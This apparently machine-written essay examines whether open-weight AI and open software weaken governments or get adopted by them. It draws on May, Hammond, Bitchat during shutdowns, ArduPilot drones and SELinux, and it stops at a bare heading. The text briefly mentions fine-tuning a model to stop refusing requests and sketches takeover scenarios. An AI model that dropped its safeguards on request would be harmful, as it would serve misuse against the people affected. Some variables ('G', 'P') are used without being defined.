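# Open-source AI and state power: can governments be threatened by open software, or will they adopt it?

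## Open-source AI, state power and the two claims in dispute

Open-source AI is the loose popular name for artificial intelligence systems that anyone can download, run and alter. The name comes from open-source software, whose source code (the instructions that programmers write) anyone may use, study, change and pass on. People disagree about what such AI will do to governments. Some expect it to weaken them by giving private individuals and groups abilities that only states and large firms used to have. Others answer that a government can download the same files as everyone else, add its own data, staff and computers, and become stronger. A third group is less concerned with the strength of governments and values open release as a guard against concentrated control, in which a few people in a company or a government decide what the most capable AI systems do.

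### What "open" means for a program and for a model

The best-known open-source software is Linux, an operating system that runs most of the world's computers, including web servers and most phones (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, *Open-Access AI*, 2024). Outsiders can improve it by sending in changes for the project to merge. The chipmakers Intel and AMD, for example, maintain the parts of Linux that support their own hardware. On his weblog, the programmer Willison (2007) posted a passage that compares this arrangement to science, with open publication, peer review and recognition for the best work.

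Outsiders who dislike a project's direction can also fork it, which means copying the code and developing a separate version. The office suite LibreOffice began as a fork of OpenOffice after the software company Oracle bought Sun, which had run the project badly, according to a Lifeboat Foundation blog post.

An AI model differs from ordinary software because nobody writes its most important part by hand. In training, a developer feeds a very large body of text or other data through a network of simple calculations and adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the outputs are good. Running the finished model to get answers or actions, as when someone asks a chatbot a question, is called inference. Both training and inference need compute, meaning specialised chips and the power and buildings that go with them, but training a large model needs vastly more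 of it than answering one question. A small model can run at home. Late in 2026, Willison ran Qwen 3.8 27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on his laptop.

Fine-tuning, which comes between training and inference, is a further round of training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Nobel and colleagues give the example of an engineer who retrains a general language model on lyrics from Stephen Sondheim's musicals so that it writes songs in his style.

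A closed model stays on the computers of its developer or a licensed host, and customers reach it through an app or interface, such as ChatGPT, that the company can shut off. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune its models, but they must put their data on OpenAI's servers and follow its rules about what the data may contain. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without asking permission. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open weights as the only way a user can truly own an AI. A supplier can end a ministry's access to a closed model overnight, but nobody can recall weights that the ministry has already copied.

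Open weights fall well short of open source, so Nobel and colleagues prefer the term "open-access AI." Their test case is Meta's Llama 3.2. Its license requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to seek Meta's permission, and it forbids certain uses, while the standard definition of open source rules out discrimination between users or purposes. Meta could fix most of this with a few changes to the license. The harder problem is that Meta published neither the training data nor the details of how it trained the model. Training works like lossy compression, so nobody can work backwards from the weights to recover exactly what went into them.

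Nobel and colleagues conclude from this that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have used Llama 2 to build Llama 3. They contrast this with Apple, which could build the core of its operating systems on open-source code because it had the source code, not just the finished programs. They even say that true forks of open-weight models are impossible.

That seems somewhat too strong. Anyone who holds the weights can keep training them on whatever data they like, and for many purposes an altered copy is as useful as a fork. But someone who has only the weights still depends on the developer for the next version, unless they can find the data and compute to train a successor from scratch. Some governments could do that, but few private groups could.

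### What a government's power consists of

State power has several parts, and AI need not affect them all in the same direction. The most basic is force, which means having soldiers and police who can compel people to do things and stop rivals from doing the same. Taxation pays for this force and for everything else the state does. Law enforcement identifies people who break the rules and penalizes them. All of these depend on information about the population, such as where people live, what they earn and own and, in some countries, what they say in private. A tax office, for example, cannot tax income it does not know about. Political scientists use the term state capacity for a government's ability to tax, police, administer and enforce its decisions. Much of this work is reading, sorting and matching records, which language models can do.

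State power is also relative. A government may tighten its hold over its own citizens while falling behind a foreign rival or becoming dependent on a company. Claims that AI "strengthens the state" often leave unclear whether the state gains power relative to its citizens, foreign rivals or companies.

Software can threaten a government by helping people evade it. An encrypted messaging app hides conversations from a wiretap. An AI model on a private laptop may provide information that the authorities have banned, and there is no company in between that they could order to block it. The government mostly loses information this way, along with tax revenue.

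Software can also help people attack a government, for instance by making it easier to break into official computers or plan violence against officials. Such attacks can damage the government's ability to function and, in the extreme case, its superiority in force.

Software can also threaten a government more slowly, by replacing something it provides. People who keep their savings in a privately run digital currency or settle disputes through a private arbitration service need the state a little less, and may become less willing to pay for it. This can happen without anyone breaking a law, so it is the hardest of these threats to police.

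Governments can co-opt open software, which means adopting, altering or funding it for their own ends, with or without its authors' consent. In the simplest case, a benefits agency installs a model as the developer released it and uses it to sort mail. A police force might go further and fine-tune a model on its own case files, or train it to stop refusing certain requests. A government can also steer the project itself, so that the next version suits its needs from the start.

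A government that wants a change in Linux can hire programmers and submit the code, as Intel and AMD do. It cannot do the same with an open-weight model because, as Nobel and colleagues argue, outsiders cannot confidently propose improvements to something whose training data they have never seen. To influence the next version, it has to work through the developer, using money, a contract or a law.

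### Why both claims can be true

Open AI can threaten governments and also be adopted by them, because the first claim is about what other people can do with it and the second is about what officials can do with it. Both claims already hold for ordinary software. An intruder who breaks into a ministry's network may run the same operating system as the ministry's own technicians, and encryption that keeps a smuggler's messages from the police also keeps an embassy's messages from foreign spies. Evidence that armies use an open model therefore does not refute the claim that it threatens the state, nor does evidence that criminals use it refute the claim that the state will benefit.

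The two sides disagree only when each makes a claim about AI's net effect on state power. Suppose AI lets a fraud squad work through its files ten times as fast, but also lets fraudsters commit twenty times as many frauds. The squad has adopted the technology successfully and is still losing. If the numbers were reversed, it would be winning. The outcome therefore depends on how much each party gains from AI. Since everyone can download the same model, that depends on what other resources they have. The answer may also differ between countries, because a rich state with its own data centres can do more with the model than a poor one with neither chips nor engineers.

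### How the question arose in AI

People were arguing about open AI and power well before today's chatbots. Hibbard's 2008 paper *Open Source AI* warned that AI might enable a small group of humans to take dictatorial control over the rest, and proposed open designs as a remedy, mainly because transparency discourages corruption. Hibbard admitted that openness would also help malicious and incompetent builders, but he argued that progress would be gradual, that the public would have time to react, and that democratic governments, with "technological resources much greater than any other institution", would win a race based on an open design. One of the first advocates of open AI was thus relying on the strength of the state to make openness safe. So far, he has been too confident that governments would lead, because private companies have built the leading models.

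A sharper exchange took place on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI risk, in about 2010 and 2011. One commenter argued that open-source development would even out the balance of power and make it less likely that a corrupt organisation would end up with the most advanced machine intelligence. He thought the worst abuses in the software industry had come from sellers of proprietary programs, whose customers have to accept whatever the seller provides. If an open project turns unethical, he argued, people can fork it and make an ethical version. He cited LibreOffice, then only a few months old, as a case of developers protecting themselves and their users from a new owner.

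His opponent replied that open-source projects may look better behaved only because organisations inclined to abuse people do not publish their code. The opponent added that a fork gives you good software of your own but does not protect you from a harmful AI that somebody else runs.

The second reply is right that forking a hostile army's program, which only copies it, does not stop the army. But the first commenter answered that having good software of your own is a kind of defence, because it helps you anticipate attacks and prepare for them, while people facing a secret system on someone else's server have no defence at all. How good this answer is depends on whether AI favours the defender and how much hardware each side has, which neither commenter could settle in a comment thread.

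The opponent also listed four conditions that must all hold for open code to prevent one party from pulling ahead, and gave each a probability. AI systems must never reach a point of sudden, runaway self-improvement (0.4). No bad organisation may combine the shared code with improvements it keeps secret (0.2). Competing AIs must remain in a stable balance of power at every stage (0.05). It must be impossible to gain capability by giving up some of the stability of an AI's goals (0.5). Multiplied together as if they were independent, these probabilities come to 0.002, or one chance in 500. The figures are guesses, so the product deserves little weight.

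The condition about secret improvements matters most for governments because it concerns co-option, in which a government takes open software, adds its own improvements and doesn't share them. The defender of openness thought that condition even less likely to hold than his opponent did, and fully expected some organisations to keep their code secret. He argued that open developers would still do better by cooperating with one another, and that it would be worse if everyone kept their code secret.

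OpenAI brought the argument to a much larger public in 2015. In an interview quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*, its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, said that many AIs in many hands would be safer than a single dominant one, because most people are good and could together contain the occasional bad actor. Altman said that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone, and that people who repurposed it would not have to share the result.

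Slate Star Codex, a blog that took the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously, was unpersuaded, partly because the founders seemed to have forgotten about the government. It argued that if a company or person using AI became even a quarter as powerful as the state, the state would probably notice and act. If an AI could defeat the American military before anyone responded, giving the research to everybody would be reckless. This is a good argument against the fear of a sudden private takeover. It applies much less to evasion and replacement, which can weaken a government for years without any single rival growing large enough to alarm it.

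Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, also had doubts about openness. In a message reproduced by Willison (2024), he argued that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He worried that, if AI improved very suddenly and safe systems were harder to build than unsafe ones, publishing everything would help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware". Governments are the obvious candidates for that description outside the largest companies.

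### Open-weight models in late 2026

In 2024 Meta's Llama was the most popular open-weight family, and firms such as Goldman Sachs, AT&T and DoorDash were using it for customer service, document review and writing code, according to Nobel and colleagues. Llama has since lost its lead, and by late 2026 many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which has drawn governments into disputes over whether to restrict them. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a margin that varies with the measure. Users of open-weight models range from hobbyists with a laptop to banks, government agencies and armies. Open-weight AI also still has support in American industry, and Astral Codex Ten reports that some of Silicon Valley's biggest companies signed an open letter backing it in 2026.

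## The view that openly released AI weakens governments

In the 1980s, decades before open-weight AI, cryptographers hoped and argued that freely copied software would shrink the state. People who now expect AI to weaken governments use much of the same reasoning, though some of them dread the outcome.

### May's untraceable markets

In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, written in mid-1988, Timothy May predicted that two people would soon be able to exchange messages, do business and negotiate contracts without learning each other's legal names. Networks would pass encrypted messages through so many relays that nobody could trace them. Public-key encryption, which lets strangers write to each other in secret without first agreeing on a key, had existed in theory for about a decade. May thought that ten more years of faster computers would make the scheme affordable and "essentially unstoppable".

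May's tools would hide the facts officials need to tax and police, such as who sold what to whom. Traders could manage without legal names, because a pseudonym with a long record of honest dealing would count for far more than a credit rating did then.

May expected the state to object to cryptography by citing drug dealers, tax evaders and national security, and he conceded that many of these worries would be valid. He predicted that anonymous markets would deal in state secrets and stolen goods, and that some might even offer assassinations. But he didn't think any of this would stop the technology from spreading. Printing had reduced the power of the medieval guilds, and he expected cryptography to do the same to governments and corporations.

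May read the manifesto at the founding meeting of the Cypherpunks, a group of privacy activists and programmers, in September 1992 and posted it online unchanged that November. Around that time, the writer Kevin Kelly suggested to him that the tax authorities would answer every new disguise with a new method of surveillance. May dismissed this, saying "Encryption always wins," in an exchange kept in Elon University's collection of old predictions.

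Kelly's argument held up better. Well-designed encryption still defeats wiretaps, but governments kept collecting taxes because most income and property leave traces outside encrypted channels. Employers report wages, banks report interest, and assessors can inspect houses.

### Hammond's path from cheap information to a weaker state

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a similar forecast about AI with far less enthusiasm in his essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023). The Leviathan is the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a sovereign strong enough to stop people from preying on one another. Hammond was an anarchist in his teens but came to think that an anarchic world would soon return to central governments unless technology changed dramatically. He now suspects that AI is such a change.

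Hammond starts with a thought experiment in which everyone can suddenly buy cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing, and that work on old photographs too. People might give up on privacy, or they might line their walls and underwear with lead. The government might ban the glasses and create an inspectorate to find them. Hammond rules out a fourth possibility, that everyone chooses not to use the glasses, because each person gains from owning a pair whatever the others do.

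Hammond sees AI as very nearly a pair of these glasses. A model can recognise people by their gait, work out what someone is typing from the sound of the keys, and locate bodies in a room from disturbances in the WiFi signal. He adds that a snapshot of a face can serve as a lie detector with better than 93% accuracy. That figure deserves suspicion, since a system that does well on recorded test cases may do much worse on strangers with something to hide. But his argument depends only on machines getting steadily better and cheaper at finding facts that used to stay private because finding them took too much work.

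Apple can refuse to carry an app that digitally undresses pedestrians, but Hammond expects the underlying technology to be so cheap and widely available as open source that Apple's refusal will make little difference.

The next step in the argument is that governments adopt AI more slowly than private firms and individuals, who can start using a new model within days. In Hammond's account, an American agency first has to deal with procurement rules, interagency review, lawsuits, the Senate filibuster and the objections of public-sector unions. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025), which he later co-wrote, cites a field study that supports him. A government had introduced a system for detecting fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms it flagged did not exist. But the tax department was slow and inconsistent in following up, because it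 had no clear procedure for acting on the flags.

Constitutional limits slow the state further. Hammond gives the example of a nearly perfect AI lie detector. Prosecutors could not use it on an unwilling defendant, because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from forced self-incrimination. Most private organisations face no such limit. Federal law forbids employers from demanding lie-detector tests, but he thinks the law would be unenforceable once employers could test people by secretly recording their faces.

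Hammond infers "a net weakening of liberal governments relative to the rest of society" from these constraints and from the slower spread of AI inside government.

He also describes how this might look in the United States by the late 2030s if its government barely changes. Tax revenue falls, partly because income shifts from wages to capital and partly because AI accountants make everyone's finances more complicated. Lawsuits written with AI swamp the courts, so businesses turn to private arbitrators. Neighbourhoods buy drones and link their doorbell cameras into a private surveillance network. The federal government still exists, but it mostly buys services from others.

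Hammond offers ride-sharing as a small precedent. He says that in markets like New York City, taxis fell from about 90% of trips to about 10% in five years, and control of the market passed from a public commission to private platforms. But New York's government did eventually catch up. The city's taxi commission still licenses Uber drivers, and in 2018 the city stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars.

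A slow government can still catch up if private alternatives have not become permanent by then. Constitutional limits last longer, but they constrain the state less than Hammond suggests, because police often obtain surveillance data that was collected privately. Police who may not build a camera network can ask homeowners for their doorbell footage or get a warrant for it, and an agency can buy records from a data broker.

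Much of his scenario would also happen without any open models. In it, open-source AI thrives but falls further behind closed models around 2030, and companies provide most of the services that replace the government's. Open release makes evasion much harder to prevent, but it contributes less to the slow replacement of public services, which closed models sold by subscription could cause just as well.

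### The narrow corridor

May would have welcomed a weaker government, but Hammond does not, and his reason comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. The state turns despotic if society is too weak, and cannot protect anyone if it is too weak itself.

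Hammond illustrates this with Switzerland and Afghanistan, which both have mountains and strong local loyalties. Switzerland divides power among 26 cantons and ranks near the top of most measures of freedom. Afghanistan's central state has been too weak to keep order, which gave the Taliban an opening to supply their own.

Bullock and colleagues apply the corridor to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental work. They fear that AGI could push a free society out of the corridor on either side. On one side is the "despotic Leviathan", a government that could use AGI to analyse every camera feed continuously and punish offences that police now overlook. As an early example, they describe a 2022 recall of Tesla's self-driving software, which had learned from human drivers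 to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. People do this all the time, but regulators could see it in the software and forbid it everywhere at once.

The "absent Leviathan" lies on the other side of the corridor, where AGI spreads so widely that private groups overwhelm the state or serve people better than it does. The corridor is narrow because officials and citizens both keep pushing for more power, and a new technology can shift the balance before institutions adjust.

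Much of the contest is over what the political scientist James C. Scott called legibility, meaning how easily a government can see what its people are doing. Bullock and colleagues expect an arms race in which AGI would help the state analyse bank records, movements and messages in bulk, but would also help individuals set up opaque financial structures or invent false identities. The volume of activity by billions of AI agents might also hide a good deal from the state.

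They point out that digital technology has already both helped and hindered governments. Electronic payments exposed transactions that cash had hidden and helped suppress black markets in countries such as India, while cryptocurrencies gave money launderers new options. This is close to what Kelly predicted to May.

Hammond and his co-authors treat both dangers as real and say that the result depends on who uses the technology and how. This position is more cautious and more defensible than his 2023 forecast. The corridor describes well what a free country could lose, but it predicts very little. Nobody has a way to measure the state's power against society's, so a supporter of the theory could explain either outcome after the fact.

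### Why frightened governments may end up stronger

Hammond writes that once governments see AI as a threat to their sovereignty, they will feel tempted to "clamp down in a totalitarian fashion". If they clamped down, open release would have weakened them only for a while, and the new controls might leave them stronger than before.

Hammond's main precedent is September 2001, when 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people. Letters containing anthrax killed five more soon afterwards. The United States responded with the Patriot Act and new surveillance programmes and airport searches. Hammond thinks this was an overreaction. The fear of Islamist terrorism has since faded, but the security measures remain, and officials have used some of them against domestic threats.

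Fewer than 2% of Americans have a peanut allergy, yet many shared spaces ban peanuts for everyone. He expects dangerous misuse of AI to be rare too, but a few cases may be enough to prompt restrictions on everyone. He therefore warns open-source enthusiasts that releasing dangerous capabilities faster than society can build defences might bring on the surveillance state they fear.

This is in some tension with his remark that Western democracies are unlikely ever to control AI as strictly as China does. He could reply that voters reject such controls in quiet times and accept them after an attack, as roughly happened with airport security. But then the clampdown would depend on a disaster. Legislators would not pass a law like the Patriot Act if open AI only reduced tax collection by a percent or two a year.

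The history Hammond cites also suggests that governments' weakness may be temporary. He links the spread of printing to the English Civil War of the 1640s, which broke out after printed dissent had made it much easier for radicals to find one another. Parliament's legal controls over the press all but collapsed in 1643. But he thinks printing helped create the centralised nation-state in the long run. When May cited printing as the technology that broke the guilds, he drew only the lesson that it weakened established powers.

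Better evidence comes from a study by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, which Hammond summarises. They studied the American federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905 by comparing places that railways and telegraph lines reached at different times. The bureaucracy grew where these links let politicians in Washington monitor distant officials. Like railways and the telegraph, AI makes information easier to obtain, so the study counts against the claim that AI must shrink governments, although the telegraph did not give every citizen powers comparable to AI's.

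### Which governments have most to lose

In response to the internet-assisted uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt in 2011, China's leaders invested more heavily in online surveillance and other controls, according to Hammond. They prevented a revolt at home, while weaker states faced crises. In 2023 Chinese regulators drafted rules requiring companies that offered models like ChatGPT to verify their users and pass security reviews. Hammond thinks widely available AI threatens such a regime more than the internet did, but the regime has money, engineers and a long head start.

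The claim does not apply equally to all governments. Software that helps people evade the authorities does most harm to governments that depend on censorship but cannot afford to do it well. They can't filter the internet selectively, as China does, so they shut it down entirely. *Ugandans, Iranians turn to Dorsey's messaging app Bitchat in web crackdowns* (Varghese, Singh and Soni, 2026) reports that digital-rights groups documented 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024.

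Attacks do the most damage to government computers that nobody competent is defending. A rich state can afford to run the same AI models that attackers use against its own systems first and fix the flaws this exposes, but a poor one may have only two or three people who know how to maintain its tax database.

Replacement by private services threatens a different group of countries, where citizens have money to spend and reasons to be dissatisfied with what the government provides. That is why Hammond, who worries about replacement more than most, writes mainly about the United States. Estonia already runs efficient public services online, so a private competitor would have less to offer there. In a collapsing state, a militia is more likely than a private company to take over the government's role.

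### Bitchat and the internet shutdowns of 2025 and 2026

A messaging app called Bitchat has come close to testing the evasion argument in practice. It contains no AI, but it is open-source and its messages don't pass through any company. Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, released it in July 2025 after what he described as a week of coding. It needs no account and no internet connection. A phone sends each message by Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, to another phone nearby, which passes it on until it reaches the recipient. Engineers call this a mesh network. Because it has no server, a government cannot stop it by ordering someone to switch one off.

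In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube and Signal, according to the Internet Society's *Content blocking in Nepal 3 September 2025* (2025). On 8 September crowds protested in Kathmandu, partly over the ban, and the government suspended it. The prime minister resigned the next day. This was the biggest success for protesters in any country where Bitchat caught on, but it does not by itself show that the app helped.

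The evidence does not support this view. Protos' *Nepal protests drive spike in Bitchat downloads* relies on one of the app's developers, who said that the jump in Nepal was larger than an earlier one in Indonesia, which had reached 12,000 downloads a day. Even if he is right, download counts don't show that people used the app to send messages, let alone to protest. TikTok and Viber had registered with the government as it demanded and were not on the list of blocked platforms, so Nepalis still had ordinary ways to reach one another. The ban on other platforms probably did more to bring people into the streets than any app that got around it.

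Uganda was a harder test, because the government cut off the whole internet. Bobi Wine, the main opposition candidate for president, expected this and urged his supporters in late December 2025 to install Bitchat. By 14 January it was at the top of the country's app stores, with more than 28,000 downloads since the start of the year, according to data from the research firm Apptopia used by Varghese and colleagues. But a Bitchat developer quoted in Torpey's *Jack Dorsey’s Bitchat Sees Downloads Spike in Uganda Over Internet Shutdown Worries* claimed hundreds of thousands of installs on Android phones alone, or roughly 1% of the population.

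Copies installed from outside the official stores might explain some of this gap, but it isn't clear that they could explain a tenfold difference. The gap matters because Bluetooth has a short range, so a mesh needs other users nearby. If the lower figure is right, fewer than one in a thousand Ugandans had installed the app that year, and most of them would have found nobody in range unless they were in a crowd.

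OONI's *Uganda blocked social media following 2026 general election* (2026) uses measurements to show that the shutdown lasted from 13 to 18 January, including election day, and that WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram and X stayed blocked when the internet came back. President Yoweri Museveni won a seventh term. His security forces had detained hundreds of opposition supporters and fired live bullets at campaign events, and a messaging app cannot protect people from either.

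Use of Bitchat also more than tripled in Iran during the protests of January 2026. It rose again in March, when the government imposed a blackout during American and Israeli air strikes. After 19 days, 99% of the country was offline, according to The National's *Offline apps such as Bitchat offer alternatives as Iran war affects internet* (2026). The technology analyst Benedict Evans had doubted from the start that Bluetooth had enough range, or Bitchat enough users close together, for such a network to work. The figures from Iran don't show whether he was right, because they count how often people opened the app, not how many messages arrived.

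The best evidence of how people use Bitchat comes from India. In July 2026 tens of thousands of young Indians protested in Delhi over leaked exam papers, and the authorities repeatedly cut mobile internet around the protest site. Bitchat downloads in India rose more than eightfold in a week, and the app passed 250,000 daily users on 22 July, a record, according to CNA's *Preparing for disruption*. Business Standard's *What is Bitchat, Jack Dorsey's messaging app removed from app stores?* (2026) reports that India accounted for about 85% of the app's worldwide downloads that week, up from about 1% in the month before. The app had several times more daily users than there were protesters, so many users must have been trying it out away from the protest.

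In the crowd, people mostly used Bitchat to find one another. According to National Herald's *What govt's midnight order to take down BitChat means to protesters* (2026), it was especially useful to students from outside Delhi who had lost their friends and could not phone their families. Protesters and rights groups say that the authorities jammed Bluetooth at the site, which would have disabled the app. Nigam Mishra, a 22-year-old software entrepreneur who helped to spread the app, told CNA that it works less well than WhatsApp but lets separated friends stay in touch. Srinivas Kodali, a technology researcher, said that it works well in a dense crowd but is of limited use in a real shutdown.

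Bitchat gave protesters back a little of what the shutdown had taken from them, over a distance of a few dozen metres. The Indian government ordered the code-hosting site GitHub to take down the app's code in July and had Apple remove the app from its Indian store in October. It also kept using shutdowns. Hindustan Times' *Bitchat access removed in India after Centre's demand* reports that the government cut off the internet for 12 hours on 2 October within 1.5 kilometres of the same site. The government did all this in response to a modest nuisance, which fits Hammond's prediction of a clampdown better than his prediction of a weaker state.

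An open-weight model on a laptop does not share Bitchat's main weakness, which is needing other users nearby. But it cannot send its answers to anyone else while the network is down, so it is less useful than Bitchat for helping a crowd act together.

### ArduPilot and the strike on Russian air bases

Open software has also helped inflict serious military damage on a powerful state. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with small drones running ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that hobbyists started in the late 2000s. Chris Anderson, one of its founders, recognised the program in footage Ukraine released. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that 117 drones took part. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit, of which about 10 were destroyed. Even on the lower count, Russia lost strategic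 bombers it could not easily replace.

May and Hammond were mainly concerned with private people outgrowing their governments, but this was an attack by one government on another. The autopilot was free to everyone, but the operation also required an intelligence service, explosives and long preparation, which Ukraine had because it is a state at war. A small armed group could download the same program but would still lack most of the rest. The strike shows that free software can help a weaker state hurt a stronger one, but Russian engineers can use ArduPilot too, so the code by itself gave neither country a lasting advantage.

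## The view that governments can adopt open software and extend it

Russia's freedom to use ArduPilot illustrates a general reply to May and Hammond, which is that a government can download anything its citizens or enemies can, and can usually afford to do more with it. If so, a government willing to learn to use free software should not fear it.

### Why the government can do at least as much

A government can do at least as much with an open program as any member of the public, because officials can copy the program exactly as the public has it. They can then add things that the public lacks, such as tax records, intercepted messages, salaried engineers and large amounts of compute. If any of these additions helps, the government can do more than the public, and officials can leave out those that don't.

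Dahlgren (2024) applies this argument to the military in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*. US Army smartphones, Navy warships and missile-warning satellites already run operating systems derived from Linux. He suggests that contractors could similarly build on open AI models, modifying them with classified information, but he calls the evidence for the benefits preliminary.

The argument assumes that the government has at least as many resources as its opponent. This is a safe assumption if the opponent is a citizen with a laptop, but it fails for a poor country facing a large technology company, because the government can copy the company's open software but not its data centres. Hibbard made the same assumption in 2008 when he expected democratic governments to win a race based on open designs.

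G also measures only what officials could do with the program, and they may do much less. If an agency takes three years to approve a tool that a fraudster installed in an afternoon, the fraudster has a three-year lead. Hammond's complaint about procurement rules and lawsuits is about this shortfall, so someone can accept that G is at least P and still share his worry.

### Why licences rarely stop a government

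A government can modify software under the GNU General Public License (GPL) for its own use without publishing the changes. The GPL, which covers Linux, is one of the strictest open-source licences in common use. Anyone who gives out a modified GPL program must give the recipients its source code and let them pass it on, but this duty doesn't apply to a government that keeps its modified version to itself. Many people have misread the licence as requiring every change to be made public.

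The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, explains in the GNU Project's *Frequently Asked Questions about the GNU Licenses* that an organisation can modify a GPL program and use it internally without releasing the result. If the organisation distributes the modified program outside, it must share the source code with whoever receives a copy.

David Wennergren, then the US Department of Defense's acting chief information officer, wrote in *Clarifying Guidance Regarding Open Source Software (OSS)* (2009) that misconceptions about the law had hampered the department's use of open software. One was that the government must always publish its changes to open software, and so should keep it out of classified systems.

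Michel, Moglen and colleagues (2011) go further in *Government Computer Software Acquisition and The GNU General Public License* by treating the whole government as one organisation. On their reading, one agency can give a modified program to another just as a company can move it between departments. They count changes made inside a classified programme as private modifications, which only people with the right clearance may see. The paper is not official policy, but Eben Moglen was the Free Software Foundation's lawyer for many years and helped write the current version of the GPL.

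According to the GNU Project, giving a contractor a copy to use off-site counts as distribution, so the contractor gets the source code and the right to republish it. But a contractor may agree to write changes for a client and keep them private until the client approves their release. Secrecy law also forbids the contractor to publish classified code.

The Affero GPL, a variant for programs that people use over a network, also requires anyone who runs a modified version to offer its source code to remote users. A ministry that altered such a program and put it on a public website would have to offer the modified source code to the citizens who used it, while an intelligence agency that altered it for internal use would have to offer the code to its own analysts at most.

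An author cannot use a standard open-source licence to exclude governments, because such a licence may not discriminate between users or purposes. The GPL, for example, permits any army to run a program released under it, even if the program's author is a pacifist.

Some governments ignore licences altogether. North Korea built its operating system, Red Star OS, from open-source parts, but the copies that leaked abroad came without the source code. In some packages, the developers had put their own institute's name where the licence should be. At a 2015 talk by researchers who had analysed the system, an audience member called this a massive violation of open-source licences, and the researchers agreed. Programmers have no realistic way to sue the North Korean government over such violations.

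### How a government can be ahead and still lose

Encryption is the clearest example of why a large lead in compute may be worth little. Each bit added to a key doubles the number of possible keys that someone would have to test to read the message. If a government has a million times as much compute as the sender, the sender can cancel that advantage by making the key 20 bits longer, because 20 doublings multiply the number of keys by slightly more than a million. Encrypted messengers routinely use keys of 128 or 256 bits. Governments read encrypted messages by hacking the phone, seizing it or finding a mistake in the program.

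Attackers can also succeed with much weaker tools than defenders, because they only need to find one way in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government runs 2,000 servers with one serious flaw in each. It uses an open AI model to search them and repairs 99% of the flaws, which leaves 20. A criminal gang runs the same model on worse hardware and can find only one flaw in ten. If the gang is as likely to find the remaining flaws as any others, it will find about two of them, which is enough to get in even though the government can find about ten times as many flaws.

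This is a little unfair to the government, because the flaws it missed are probably harder than average to find. But a government that wants to be safe has to care about how many flaws remain, which the comparison between G and P does not measure.

P describes one member of the public, but a tax office may face a million people who have each used free software to hide a little income. The office may be able to unravel any one of these cases but lack the staff to unravel more than a few thousand.

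### Whether openness widens the government's lead

Even where the government's lead does matter, G being at least P does not mean that open release increased that lead. The government might have been further ahead if the software had stayed closed. To find out, one has to compare its lead in the two cases.

The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100, and show how the answer can go either way.

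| Situation if the program stays closed | Closed: public | Closed: government | Open: public | Open: government | Government's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government has privileged access to it | 20 | 70 | 60 | 80 | falls from 50 to 20 |
| A foreign supplier refuses to serve the government, which controls its citizens' computers | 10 | 20 | 15 | 60 | rises from 10 to 45 |
| Anyone may buy it, but it is expensive | 20 | 30 | 60 | 80 | rises from 10 to 20 |

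The government's score rises in every row and always stays above the public's. But its lead shrinks where it had privileged access, because open release gives the public most of what officials already had. Something similar happened with cryptography. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key encryption in the early 1970s and kept it secret. Academics in the United States rediscovered it a few years later and published it, which gave everyone the tool that May would later base his predictions on.

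Where the program is merely expensive, whether the government's lead grows depends on how one measures it. The gap doubles from 10 points to 20, but the government goes from 1.5 times as capable as the public to about 1.3 times. The gap in points matters more if the contest depends on a task that only the stronger party can do, and the ratio may matter more if the two sides are wearing each other down.

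Keeping a program closed may not keep it from the government's opponents. In *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, staff at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, report a general consensus among security specialists that open hacking and testing tools help defenders more than attackers, partly because many attackers will get such tools anyway. If the specialists are right, the public scores in the "closed" columns should often be higher, at least for skilled criminals, and openness harms the government less than it seems to. But the agency offers no measurements, and the consensus concerns tools that need some skill to use. An AI model that supplies the skill might help attackers more.

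Koch (2025), in *The Role of Open Source in an AI Arms Race*, concludes that governments have to judge each technology separately. He thinks sharing AI safety tools with an adversary is probably wise and publishing offensive tools is probably not. This is sensible, but somebody still has to estimate the scores, which is the hard part.

### SELinux

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), one of the most widely used additions to Linux. On an ordinary Linux system, the owner of a file decides who may read it, and the administrator's account can do anything. An intruder who takes over a program running with the administrator's powers therefore controls the whole machine. SELinux enforces a fixed policy on every program, whoever runs it. For example, the policy can let a web server read web pages but not the password file, even if an intruder has taken over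 the server.

The NSA released SELinux under the GPL in December 2000. Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, did not want to commit the project to one agency's scheme, so he asked for a general set of connection points that rival security systems could also use. Developers built them, the NSA's engineers adapted SELinux to use them, and SELinux joined the main version of Linux in 2003. The software company Red Hat later shipped it turned on by default, and Google began building it into Android phones in 2013.

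The GPL would have allowed the NSA to keep SELinux private. By publishing it, the NSA got other people to test and maintain the code, and improved the security of the commercial systems that American agencies buy. Outsiders have been reading and rewriting SELinux for more than two decades, and nobody has shown that it contains a back door.

The NSA's code, SELinux, raised both G and P. It now protects the phones of people the NSA would like to spy on. It also protects North Korea's Red Star OS, whose developers installed it with their own rules. To each government, other governments are part of the public, so its rivals can adopt and extend whatever it publishes.

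### Red Star OS

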